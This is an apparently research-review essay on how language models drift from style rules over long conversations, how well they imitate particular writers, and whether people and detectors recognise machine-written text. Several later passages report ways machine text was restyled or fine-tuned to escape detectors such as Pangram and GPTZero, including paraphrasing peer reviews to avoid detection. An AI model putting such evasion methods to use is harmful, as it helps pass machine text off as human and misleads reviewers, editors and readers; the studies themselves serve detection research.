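An answer counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at that turn. The table shows how far accuracy fell from turn 1 to turn 50, both on average across 11 models and for the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Rules in force | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | just over 11% |
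| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The researchers measured accuracy separately at each turn, so this is drift. With a constant error rate, the fiftieth answer would have been as accurate as the first. The large fall in the third row is partly because models had three rules to follow instead of one. But once they had the third rule, they did worse than models given all three at the start, so the timing also mattered.

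Another model judged the answers. In a separate check, it wrongly failed about 12% of answers that followed their rule. Such mistakes lower the measured accuracy at every turn, but they would make it decline from turn to turn only if later answers were harder to judge.

When the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns, accuracy returned each time to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The models could still follow a new instruction late in a conversation, so their accuracy depended on how long ago the user had given it. However, accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had after the first turn. The models may have been imitating earlier answers in the conversation, many of which did not follow the new rule, but Canaverde and colleagues did not test that explanation.

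Ten of the 11 models had open weights, and the eleventh was one of Google's smaller models. The largest commercial models may well drift less. None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Models that can recite the rules they break

To test whether drift is simple forgetting, Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, checked whether models that broke a rule could still repeat it. The study used seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model developed a research proposal from a brief with five to eight firm requirements and a few forbidden moves. In some runs it wrote a single proposal, and in others it worked for six turns, during which the user either wrote only "Continue" or pressed for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns,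 Kruthof also asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the brief.

The models restated the rules almost perfectly but still broke them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs under pressure in which a model stretched or broke at least one requirement it could restate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as a stricter judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, and Opus classed most of the failures as stretches. But people who rated a sample of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same trend, marking an outright violation in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

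Kruthof points out that restating the brief is not a test of memory, because the brief was still in the conversation. The result does show that the rules were still accessible. It is compatible with weakened attention to them, because a request to restate the rules directs the model to them, while "Make it more novel" does not.

The user's requests affected adherence more than the number of turns did. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 in a single turn, 3.66 after six neutral turns and 3.45 after six turns of pressure. A different judge scored one of the seven models in the neutral runs, so the difference between the first two averages is uncertain. The experiment concerned budgets and study designs and did not measure prose. A comparable case in writing would be a user who bans dramatic contrasts and then asks three times for a punchier draft. Each request is reasonable, but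 together they favour the sentences the user banned.

*Drift No More?* (2025) came closer to testing style. A model had to keep to three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words while the user asked it to become more conversational and add a personal anecdote. According to Kruthof, the study found that drift settled at a stable level instead of steadily worsening. In Kruthof's own runs under pressure, adherence also levelled off after the second turn. That is encouraging for very long conversations. However, a model that becomes more conversational on request is following the user's latest instruction, so some of this "drift" is a reasonable way to resolve a contradiction.

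### One long text

There is less evidence on long single outputs, and most of it concerns length or task requirements. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), models had to write texts of up to 500 sections, some of which had to meet special requirements. Most models managed this in texts of 5 to 50 sections. In texts of 500 sections, 100 sections had to meet a requirement, and no model got more than 40 of them right.

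Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, produced fewer correct sections in a 500-section text than in a 200-section one. A constant error rate can't explain this, because the longer text would then contain more correct sections. But the models may have stopped early or skipped sections, and missing sections count as failures even if the models followed the rules in everything they wrote. The drop may therefore reflect unfinished texts rather than drift in style.

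Models often stop before reaching the requested length. *LongWeave* (2025) asked models for articles of up to 8,000 tokens, and most missed the target by more as it got longer. Qwen-Long averaged about 1,700 tokens when the target was 8,000. Tests of long outputs may therefore cover only medium-length ones.

*LongWeave* also includes one of the few tests of editorial rules in long articles. It gives the model facts written in the wrong form, such as "7 apples", and checks whether the article contains "seven apples". Models that wrote more did not consistently do better or worse overall. This result compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a single model follows the rules less closely towards the end of an article.

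Freeburg's small test with 5,000-word essays is still the most direct evidence on machine-sounding habits in long texts. The explicit ban on dashes removed only about half of GPT-4.1's dashes, a smaller share than in the short essays. With only three essays, the difference could be chance. Nobody appears to have tracked "not X but Y" sentences or stock phrases page by page through a current model's long texts, with and without an instruction to avoid them.

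### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI has recommended repeating a formatting instruction during long conversations. *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025), as quoted in a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *FYI*, warns that models may occasionally stop following a markdown instruction in the system prompt as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI had seen "consistent adherence" when developers repeated the instruction every three to five user messages. It gave no figures for adherence and made no claim about wording or tone.

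The GPT-6.2 guide has no such advice, but it describes a change in where instructions go. A developer can send instructions in a separate field of each request, and from GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's system places them after the conversation instead of before it, so they are always the last thing before the answer, much like a reminder. OpenAI does not present the change as a fix for drift, and it recommends putting permanent instructions at the start, where its system can reuse earlier processing.

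Anthropic's older guide *Keep Claude in character* suggested periodically reminding the model of its role, particularly if it began to deviate. By April 2026, the company was sending reminders itself. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* mentions a "long_conversation_reminder", which Anthropic may add to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions.

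Three months later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) listed "Repeat yourself" among outdated practices. Earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow those at the end of the context. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic removed the repetitions from Claude Code, its programming agent, and cut the system prompt by more than 80% overall, with no measurable loss in its coding tests. Those tests measure whether the code works, so a model could pass them and still return to its usual phrasing after forty messages.

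Anthropic still supports some use of reminders. *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a page in its developer documentation, explains how to insert new instructions partway through a conversation and describes reminders that disappear after one turn so that copies don't accumulate. The examples concern tools, code and permissions, but a developer could use the same feature for a style rule.

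### Keeping a rule in force

Repeating the rule is the easiest remedy and has the best support. Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt again before user messages, which worked about as well as split-softmax overall and better in later turns. However, they tested only five system prompts, and the copies took up space in the context. In *SEQUOR*, accuracy recovered after each new rule, which also suggests that recent instructions are more effective, although those rules were not repeats of earlier ones.

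Reminders don't always work, however. Kruthof had models stop after the second and fourth turns to reflect on the brief, which reduced violations in some models but not in others. Average adherence was 3.46 with these checkpoints and 3.45 without them. The pressure continued after each checkpoint, which may be why they had so little effect. On OpenAI's forum, one user reported that reminders about em dashes worked for about two drafts. Putting the rule in the same message as each request for new text therefore makes sense, because the rule is then recent and directly relevant to the task.

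Writing a long text section by section gives the user more chances to repeat the rule. Without that repetition, violations could become more likely, because working in sections turns one long output into a conversation, and Li and colleagues found that attention to the instructions dropped between turns. The earlier sections also stay in the context as examples, including any violations. The user can correct each section before asking for the next, or start a new conversation for each section with the rule and a short outline. A new conversation removes the old examples, but the model can no longer see what it has already said and may repeat itself. None of these studies compared the three approaches for prose style.

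A program can find every em dash or listed phrase as reliably at the end of a long text as at the start. Fixing these violations is harder. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studies models that revise their drafts after receiving exact measurements of their violations. For length, the measure is the distance from the target divided by the target, so a 900-word draft with a 1,000-word target scores 0.1. Each task comes with a human-written text that passes the same checks, which proves that the task is possible. The researchers record whether a model returns to a draft it has already tried and whether its final draft meets all the requirements together. For instance, a model that removes a dash by splitting a sentence may break a rule about the number of sentences.

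Programs also can't detect every style problem. Boggia's counter for "not X but Y" missed about half of the cases, and a simple search can't find paragraphs that lack substance.

A final revision can remove violations left in the first draft, as Boggia's rewriting pass did in short texts. If a revision removed nine in ten violations and added none, a rate of 2% per paragraph would fall to 0.2%. The chance of at least one violation in 50 paragraphs would then be about 10%, the same as in 5 unrevised paragraphs. But revision can also add tells, as it did with "X, not Y" in the papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues studied. And if the model rewrites a 10,000-word report all at once, the revision is itself a long output and may have the same problems. It is safer to have a program or a reader mark the offending sentences, then ask the model to change only those.

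## Asking a model to write like a particular person

When a user bans dashes, goblins or stock phrases, the model replaces them with whatever is next most likely. The user can instead ask it to write like a particular person, such as themselves or a favourite author. The four ways to do this are describing the style in words, setting numerical targets for it, putting samples of the person's writing in the prompt, and training the model on that person's work, which is the only method that changes the model itself.

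### Describing the style

Someone who wants a model to draft emails in their own voice might ask for "a friendly, direct tone and short sentences". But thousands of people write that way without sounding alike, and few could say what makes their own emails different. One shortcut is to paste in some writing and ask the model to describe its style.

Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, tested such descriptions on texts whose style they knew in advance. They collected 1,010 style features, such as "Use antithesis for effect", combined up to ten of them in a prompt, and had three small open models answer questions in the resulting styles. Another small model, Ministral 8B, then described the style of the answers. Its descriptions matched the original prompts less well than prompts drawn at random from the same collection did. The random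 prompts had an advantage because they were phrased like the correct ones, but descriptions that do worse than random prompts are still a poor basis for instructions.

Better descriptions did help. The researchers used a *style embedding*, a list of numbers that a network computes from a text. The network was trained on many authors' writing to give similar numbers to texts by the same person. They trained a second network to translate these numbers into plain instructions. Ministral's answers came closer to the style of a human text when it followed these instructions than when it saw the text and had to imitate it. The main test of closeness used the same embedding as the instructions, which favours the method, but two other embeddings showed the same trend. Larger models may also describe styles better than Ministral did.

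### Setting numerical targets

A prompt can also contain measurements. In *LLM Output Compliance with Handcrafted Linguistic Features*, Olar measured ten features of 1,000 CNN articles, including the number of words and the school grade needed to read them. Olar then had five models from 2024 rewrite a passage from the eighteenth-century novel *Tristram Shandy*, ten times with these figures in the prompt and ten times without.

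All five models came closer to the target length. Olar's results imply that the typical error shrank by about 40 words in GPT-4o and about 320 in Cohere's Command R+. The target for reading level was less successful, bringing three models about half a grade closer but moving GPT-4o half a grade further away and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than a full grade. When the models rewrote an Oscar Wilde sonnet in the style of Yelp reviews, the targets mostly made the results worse than having no targets. Adding example texts to the prompt did not help consistently.

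A likely reason is that reading level depends on every word and sentence, so a model would have to keep recalculating it as it writes. Some of the apparent successes may be side effects of length, since a text with the right number of words tends to come closer to the right number of sentences and distinct verbs. Even a model that hit every target might not sound like the writer, because very different texts can have the same average sentence length.

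### Giving samples

Samples contain habits that the user has never noticed and could not describe. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models pick up these habits from the news articles, work emails, forum posts or blogs of 400 ordinary people. Each model received five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, which it had to write in that person's style.

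The researchers trained programs to judge whether two texts had the same author, and used the detector GPTZero to check whether the imitations passed as human. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators among the six models.

| Genre | Judged same author, no samples | Judged same author, five samples | Passed as human, no samples | Passed as human, five samples |
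|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 97% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% | 2% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% | 1% | 21% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 1% | 19% |

The model scored 97% for news with samples and 94% without them, so the programs were probably responding mostly to subject matter or genre, which the summary had already supplied. Blogs are a harder test. Samples doubled the score there, but about four in five imitations were still unconvincing. GPT-4o's imitations almost never passed as human except in emails, where 17% did. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is especially good at recognising OpenAI's models, so the difference between companies may reflect the detector more than the writing.

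Raising the number of samples from two to ten changed little. Using samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations harder to attribute to the right person, perhaps because the samples then showed less of the writer's range. In all four genres, giving the model the first few dozen words of the real text raised the share of imitations that passed as human.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested six models in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers chose 100 Amazon reviewers who each wrote in a very consistent style, gave each model three reviews by one of them, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation counted as successful if its style embedding was close enough to those of the samples to suggest the same author.

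Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples, whereas there were only 58 such matches between different reviews by the same people. A longer prompt that forbade copying only reduced the number to 690. That prompt also told the models to match the reviewer's rhythm, vocabulary and tone, but this made little difference to most of them, and Grok's imitations got worse.

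Reviewers were easier to imitate when their own samples closely resembled one another, but not when their style was unusual. This and the result on subject matter suggest choosing samples consistent in style but varied in topic, although neither study tested that combination directly.

### Training on a writer's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with training. The question came from copyright law, where it matters whether a model trained on an author's books can produce competing ones. Chakrabarty also led the study of professional writers' edits.

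The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They worked from the same prompts, each containing 20 excerpts from an author's work, a description of the author's style that literature students had helped write, and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

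For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works as ebooks and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the excerpts. They left the passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate out of the training data. The trained copies needed only the author's name and a summary to write a new passage, and the researchers found no verbatim copying in the results.

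The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. Nobody judged their own work. To judge style, readers also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Trained models |
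|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For the writers' judgements of quality, the ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human text. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it counts the same preference twice. If readers choose the model's passage with probability *p*, then

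odds ratio = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

A ratio of 0.13 gives a *p* of about 27%, so the writers preferred the human passage by a little under three to one. That is still a clear preference, and training reversed it.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports an earlier stage of the experiment with 131 general readers. The writers preferred human text in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the model's text in 62% when it was trained. These figures may be higher because they count the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual judgements. General readers mostly explained their choices by a passage's flow or clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so their averages combine very different tastes.

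Training had an even larger effect on the results of AI-text detectors. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from trained models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none from trained models. Neither detector flagged any human-written passages. Only 30 passages came from trained models, so 3% is a single passage and the true rate could easily be 10% or more, but the drop from 97% is far too large to be chance.

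### What prompting could not do

The prompt in this experiment contained more than most users could supply, yet Pangram flagged the results almost as often as it had flagged ordinary chat-model text in the tests by Anand and colleagues. It seldom flagged text from base models in those tests, so the author-specific copies of GPT-4o were much closer to base models in how often their text was flagged. Training on human prose seems to have removed much of the style that post-training had added, whichever author wrote the prose. Testing a model trained on books by an author other than the one being imitated would show how much of the improvement depended on the author.

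The prompted and trained models in the experiment also differed in more than method. The prompted models saw 20 excerpts, while the trained ones had learned from an author's complete works. All the trained models were copies of GPT-4o, but the prompted passages came from three different models. A newer model might do better with several whole books in its prompt. But more text alone would probably not be enough, because extra samples hardly helped the models that Wang and colleagues tested, and imitations were no better for authors with more training text.

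Several generations of newer models have since overtaken the three in the experiment. The Amazon test shows that prompting still had serious limits in models from late 2025, but none of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers' preferences may be changing faster than models' ability to imitate. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages to human ones. The quiz measured which passages people liked, not whether a model can reproduce a particular voice.

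Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 before editing, while the writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But training requires a large body of writing and access to a model that can be trained, and most people who want help with their emails have neither.

A model can learn an author's subjects as well as the style, or memorise whole passages. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) try to separate style from content in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*. They have a model rewrite the author's passages as neutral statements, then train a temporary adapter on those statements. They use this adapter to identify which directions in the model's activations mostly carry content. They then suppress those directions while training a second adapter on the original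 passages, so that it relies more on style. They report closer imitations and less memorisation than with earlier methods.

### Sounding like someone and avoiding stock phrases

Many users only want prose without stock phrases, not the style of a particular author, so a low imitation score may not matter to them. A plain, specific product review would fail the Amazon test if it didn't sound like the chosen reviewer. A perfect imitation of a writer who loves em dashes would be full of them.

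This objection to the similarity scores is fair, but some other measurements apply to both aims. *Catch Me If You Can?* found that five samples raised the share of Gemini's blog posts that passed as human from about 1% to 19%, though most still failed as imitations. Samples can therefore remove some of the machine style without reproducing the writer's own. They made very little difference to GPT-4o's blog posts, fewer than 1% of which passed.

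The literary experiment also measured quality and likeness separately. When the models had only a prompt, the trained writers preferred the human passages on both. Among these readers, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high Pangram score and a lower chance of being chosen. Cliché density and two other measured features together accounted for about 25%. Banning clichés would therefore probably have left most of the problem in place.

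None of these studies counted the familiar signs of machine writing to compare text a model wrote from samples with text it wrote when simply asked for plain prose. Someone who only wants plain prose doesn't need to take all the samples from one person. A few good texts in the right genre might work just as well.

### Editing a draft towards one's own style

A user can also let the model write a draft and then edit it by hand to sound more like themselves. In the preregistered study *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to do this for texts where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Each person wrote two texts alone and edited four drafts that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from the person's own notes.

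The researchers compared the texts using style embeddings and reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of about 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's unaided writing (*g* = 0.55) and away from the model's (*g* = 0.41), but the edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the person's (*g* = 1.43). They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the editor's unaided texts, which means that much of what people left in was the same across editors.

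The participants did not notice this gap. On average, they rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. Their ratings rose with the measured similarity, but the correlation was only 0.24.

Some participants removed em dashes and other well-known signs of machine writing. Others changed "assistance" to "help", or cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". A few added clichés of their own, so a personal style can include phrases that a ban list would remove. Participants may have missed the less well-known signs, or noticed them and not minded.

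The embeddings may also give weight to features that people don't consider part of their style. Participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks from the ones they edited, and an apology differs from wedding vows even when the same person writes both, so the comparison may understate how personal the edited drafts were.

When asked how they would write such texts in future, 58 participants said they would edit a model's draft, 20 would write alone and 3 would use the draft unedited. The texts contained invented details and were never sent, so Baumler and colleagues could not tell whether a spouse or an old friend would have noticed the difference.

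## Whether readers still recognise the text

People who tell a model to avoid a machine-sounding style often hope that readers won't recognise the text as machine-written. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) is the most direct test of that hope. The researchers collected 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from American publications such as *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*. For each article, a model wrote a counterpart from its title, subtitle, target length and publication name. Paid readers then labelled every article as human or machine, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

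The articles came in five rounds of 60, with half of each round written by humans. The machine-written articles in the first four rounds came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, respectively. For the fifth round, the researchers paid the readers to list the clues they looked for and compiled these into a guide with explanations and examples. They gave o1-pro the guide, which is more thorough than the style instructions that nearly all users will write, and told it to write articles that someone using the guide would not identify as machine-written.

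### Practised readers

Five of the readers often used language models for writing work, such as editing or copywriting, and judged all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong once, on a machine-written article from the fourth round, where o1-pro had no instruction about style. In the fifth round, the vote was right on all 60 articles.

The individual results are less consistent. The table shows the share of o1-pro's articles that each reader recognised, with the share of human articles wrongly called machine-written in brackets.

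| Reader | Plain prompt | Told to avoid known tells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| 2 | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| 3 | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| 4 | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Majority vote | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Individual readers recognised, on average, 79% of the plain articles and 74% of those written with the guide. With 30 machine articles per round, a gap this size could easily be due to chance. The readers did find the last round harder, and gave their lowest confidence rating in 15% of their judgements.

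Reader 3 had recognised at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude as machine-written, but then missed nearly all of those by o1-pro. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both often. Experience with one model can therefore lead a reader to misjudge text from the next.

Majority voting hides such failures. If five readers each missed 10% of machine articles independently, the majority would miss only about 0.9%. The errors were probably fairly independent, because the readers relied on different clues. For instance, only one noticed the names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles included someone named Emily or Sarah. A single experienced colleague's accuracy is likely to be closer to the individual results in the table than to the majority result.

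Vocabulary was the most common clue overall. Readers mentioned it in 57% of their correct explanations for o1-pro's plain articles, but in only 42% for the articles written with the guide. They also noticed some new clues in the articles written with the guide. One reader objected to wheat that "stores" a lineage and genes that are "honed", which are not stock phrases. Others pointed out that the articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than human journalists do. In every round, readers also commented on quoted experts who all sounded like the surrounding article, on needless explanation, and on a lack of surprise or humour.

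The researchers started with one excellent reader and recruited four more with a similar background, so the five are not a random sample of people who write with models. The readers knew they were looking for machine text, and they read professionally edited American journalism, against which machine habits may stand out more than in a work email. The models are now about two years old, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The near-perfect score is best taken as proof that some readers could recognise machine text from those models, even when the model had been given a detailed style instruction.

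### Casual readers

Russell and colleagues also gave the first 60 articles to four people who did not use language models for writing. These readers recognised 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the practised readers. They suspected any unusual word, whereas the practised readers knew which words models overused. They also expected machines to make more grammatical mistakes than human authors, but the machines made fewer.

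Larger studies also mostly find that readers do little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines Amazon reviewers' suspicions about books, cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy. Ramos's *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Only 2 of its 24 results on text were statistically better than chance. Many of the participants were professionals judging documents from their own field. Surgeons correctly identified the authorship of surgical manuscripts 54% of the time, and admissions readers managed 56% on medical-school applications, so knowing a subject well does not seem to help much.

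The review probably somewhat understates how well readers recognise machine-written text, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. For example, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme recognised 97% and 99% of the machine-written statements, but their results can't count as better than chance by this method because there were only two of them.

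*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 people could not distinguish news items written by people from those written by six models. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so if people saw them in that proportion, only some 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human text. The paper's counts also conflict, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five items would have produced over 5,000 judgements. All six models were from 2024 or earlier.

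Readers are better at recognising machine text when they expect it and when they have practised with feedback. In one small study that Ramos includes, 21 people chatted in writing with a partner who was either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew it might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of texts, and those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and better at judging their own ability. Many had started with wrong ideas about how rigid or readable machine text would be. In earlier work, training readers with text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, raised accuracy only to about 55%.

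Casual readers rarely recognise machine-written text, so a style instruction can do little to reduce recognition. It might still reduce suspicion, because a reader who distrusts every rare word will distrust a plain text less, whether a person or a model wrote it. None of these studies measured that effect.

### What remains in the plot

Russell also led *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a study of features unrelated to wording. The researchers had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories by human authors. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from these prompts. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, also answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often the narrative jumps in time and whether the hero's choices bring about the ending.

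The researchers removed 47 questions about style and trained a simple classifier on the answers to the other 257. It separated human from machine stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the human and machine classes, and each score reflects both missed stories and false alarms. It suits this collection because five out of six stories are by machines. Guessing "machine" every time would be right for 83% of the stories but would get a macro-F1 of only about 45%.

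These are some of the largest differences, as shares of all stories:

| Feature | Machine stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion shown mainly through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The hero's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Morally ambivalent hero | 38% | 59% |
| Specific texts or authors named | 24% | 47% |
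| Narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

No single sign in the table is enough to tell whether a model wrote a particular story. For example, half of the human-written stories also have a narrator who explains the theme. The classifier is accurate because it combines many weak signs. It scored 84.8% with only the 30 most reliable ones.

The researchers also tested whether better sentences would make the plots harder to recognise as machine-written. They had Gemini find and rewrite clichés, purple prose and other faults in 278 of its own stories, using the LAMP corpus's seven categories of fault. The classifier's score on these stories dropped from 95.5% to 93.9%.

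An instruction about sentences affects how a model expresses each event in a story, but has little effect on which events it chooses. Suppose a model writes about a woman who returns to sell her late father's boat. The events happen in order over one weekend, the buyer turns out to be kind, and by the end she has forgiven her father. The last line might be "Grief, she realised, was just another kind of tide", or "She had forgiven him." A rule against clichés would favour the second line and leave the events unchanged. Some narrative habits do sit in single sentences, and an editor can delete a line that explains the moral, but adding a subplot means planning the story again.

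The 93.2% figure may not measure plot alone. The model that answered the questions read the full stories, so their wording could have influenced its answers, and showing fear through a tight chest is arguably a matter of style. The human stories came from published anthologies, and an amateur's stories might look more like the machine ones. Wording is also still the stronger sign, since a classifier trained on the raw text reached 99.9%.

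### Whether a prompt can reach the structure

A user can ask for a story told out of order, with an open ending and two subplots. *StoryScope* did not include such a prompt, but other work suggests that prompts affect structure. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, analysed 51,240 of the same machine stories. Stories that two models wrote from one prompt differed about 41% less in plot and narration than stories from different prompts with similar content. This figure reflects both what the prompts required and what models tend to do in response, which the study could not fully separate.

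*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of the same name that estimates whether a text's ideas came from a person or a machine. The detector reads an outline of the text, with most of the original wording removed. To vary the amount of planning in the prompt, the researchers had models write new versions of human-written web documents from six increasingly detailed prompts. The shortest gave only the topic, such as a blog post about a restaurant visit. The longest gave a full outline of the human document and told the model to add nothing.

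IdeaLens flagged 95% of the texts written from a topic alone, but only 7% of those written from the full outline of a human-written document. When the outlines came from machine-written documents, it flagged over 96% at every level of detail, so longer prompts were not enough by themselves. With the human outlines, the rate fell most when prompts included the content of each part as well as its role. Asking for "an anecdote, then a counterargument" therefore probably helps much less than supplying the anecdote. Human outlines tended to include details that mattered to the point, such as a tripod blocking a camera's battery hatch, while machine outlines contained praise such as "premium audio fidelity".

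This result follows partly from the method, because IdeaLens measures only the outline, and a model that follows a human outline produces a text with that outline. The result does show that models can follow a detailed plan faithfully. But the outlines hardly made the prose less machine-sounding. Pangram 4, which classifies texts by their wording, still flagged 92% of the texts written from full human outlines.

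Detectors can flag a story as machine-written even when a person wrote every sentence. Seventeen computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of machine-written stories. The detector IdeaLens flagged 68% of them, and Pangram flagged 8%. A style instruction helps remove machine habits from a text's wording, but not from its ideas.

### Software

Commercial detectors now make few mistakes on plain machine text and on human text from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, compared three commercial tools with an open-source one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages, and those of GPTZero and Originality.ai were low. All three were less accurate on texts under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. Error rates vary widely between detectors, and the Becker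 Friedman Institute's 2025 brief on the study reports that the open-source tool misjudged up to 78% of human texts in some conditions.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three commercial tools on machine text and on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 3.8%. The tools missed at most 0.7% of plain machine text, but considerably more when a model imitated a particular author. Training a model on an author's books had an even larger effect in the experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon.

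Simply asking a model to sound human seems to have little effect on detection. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, prompted Gemini 3 Flash to write new abstracts for 642 published papers in natural prose. Pangram still flagged 97% of them as AI-written, and GPTZero flagged about 85%.

The results of more deliberate restyling vary widely. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase machine-written peer reviews to avoid detection (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*). Karr and colleagues used commercial restyling software, and Russell and colleagues used the guide to known tells. The table shows the share of texts each detector flagged. For the peer reviews, the last column also counts texts the detector labelled "mixed".

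| Study | Detector | Human text flagged | Restyled machine text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Pangram | 2% | 90% |
| Russell and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.7% | 47% |
| Saha and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 93% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPTZero | 1% | 87% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 2–3% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 4% |

The human texts in the last two studies date from before ChatGPT. The studies differ in text length, restyling method and detector version, any of which could explain the gap between 93% and 3%. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the restyled abstracts still made scientific sense. Still, a text may be machine-written even if it passes a detector that has an excellent record on text that hasn't been restyled.

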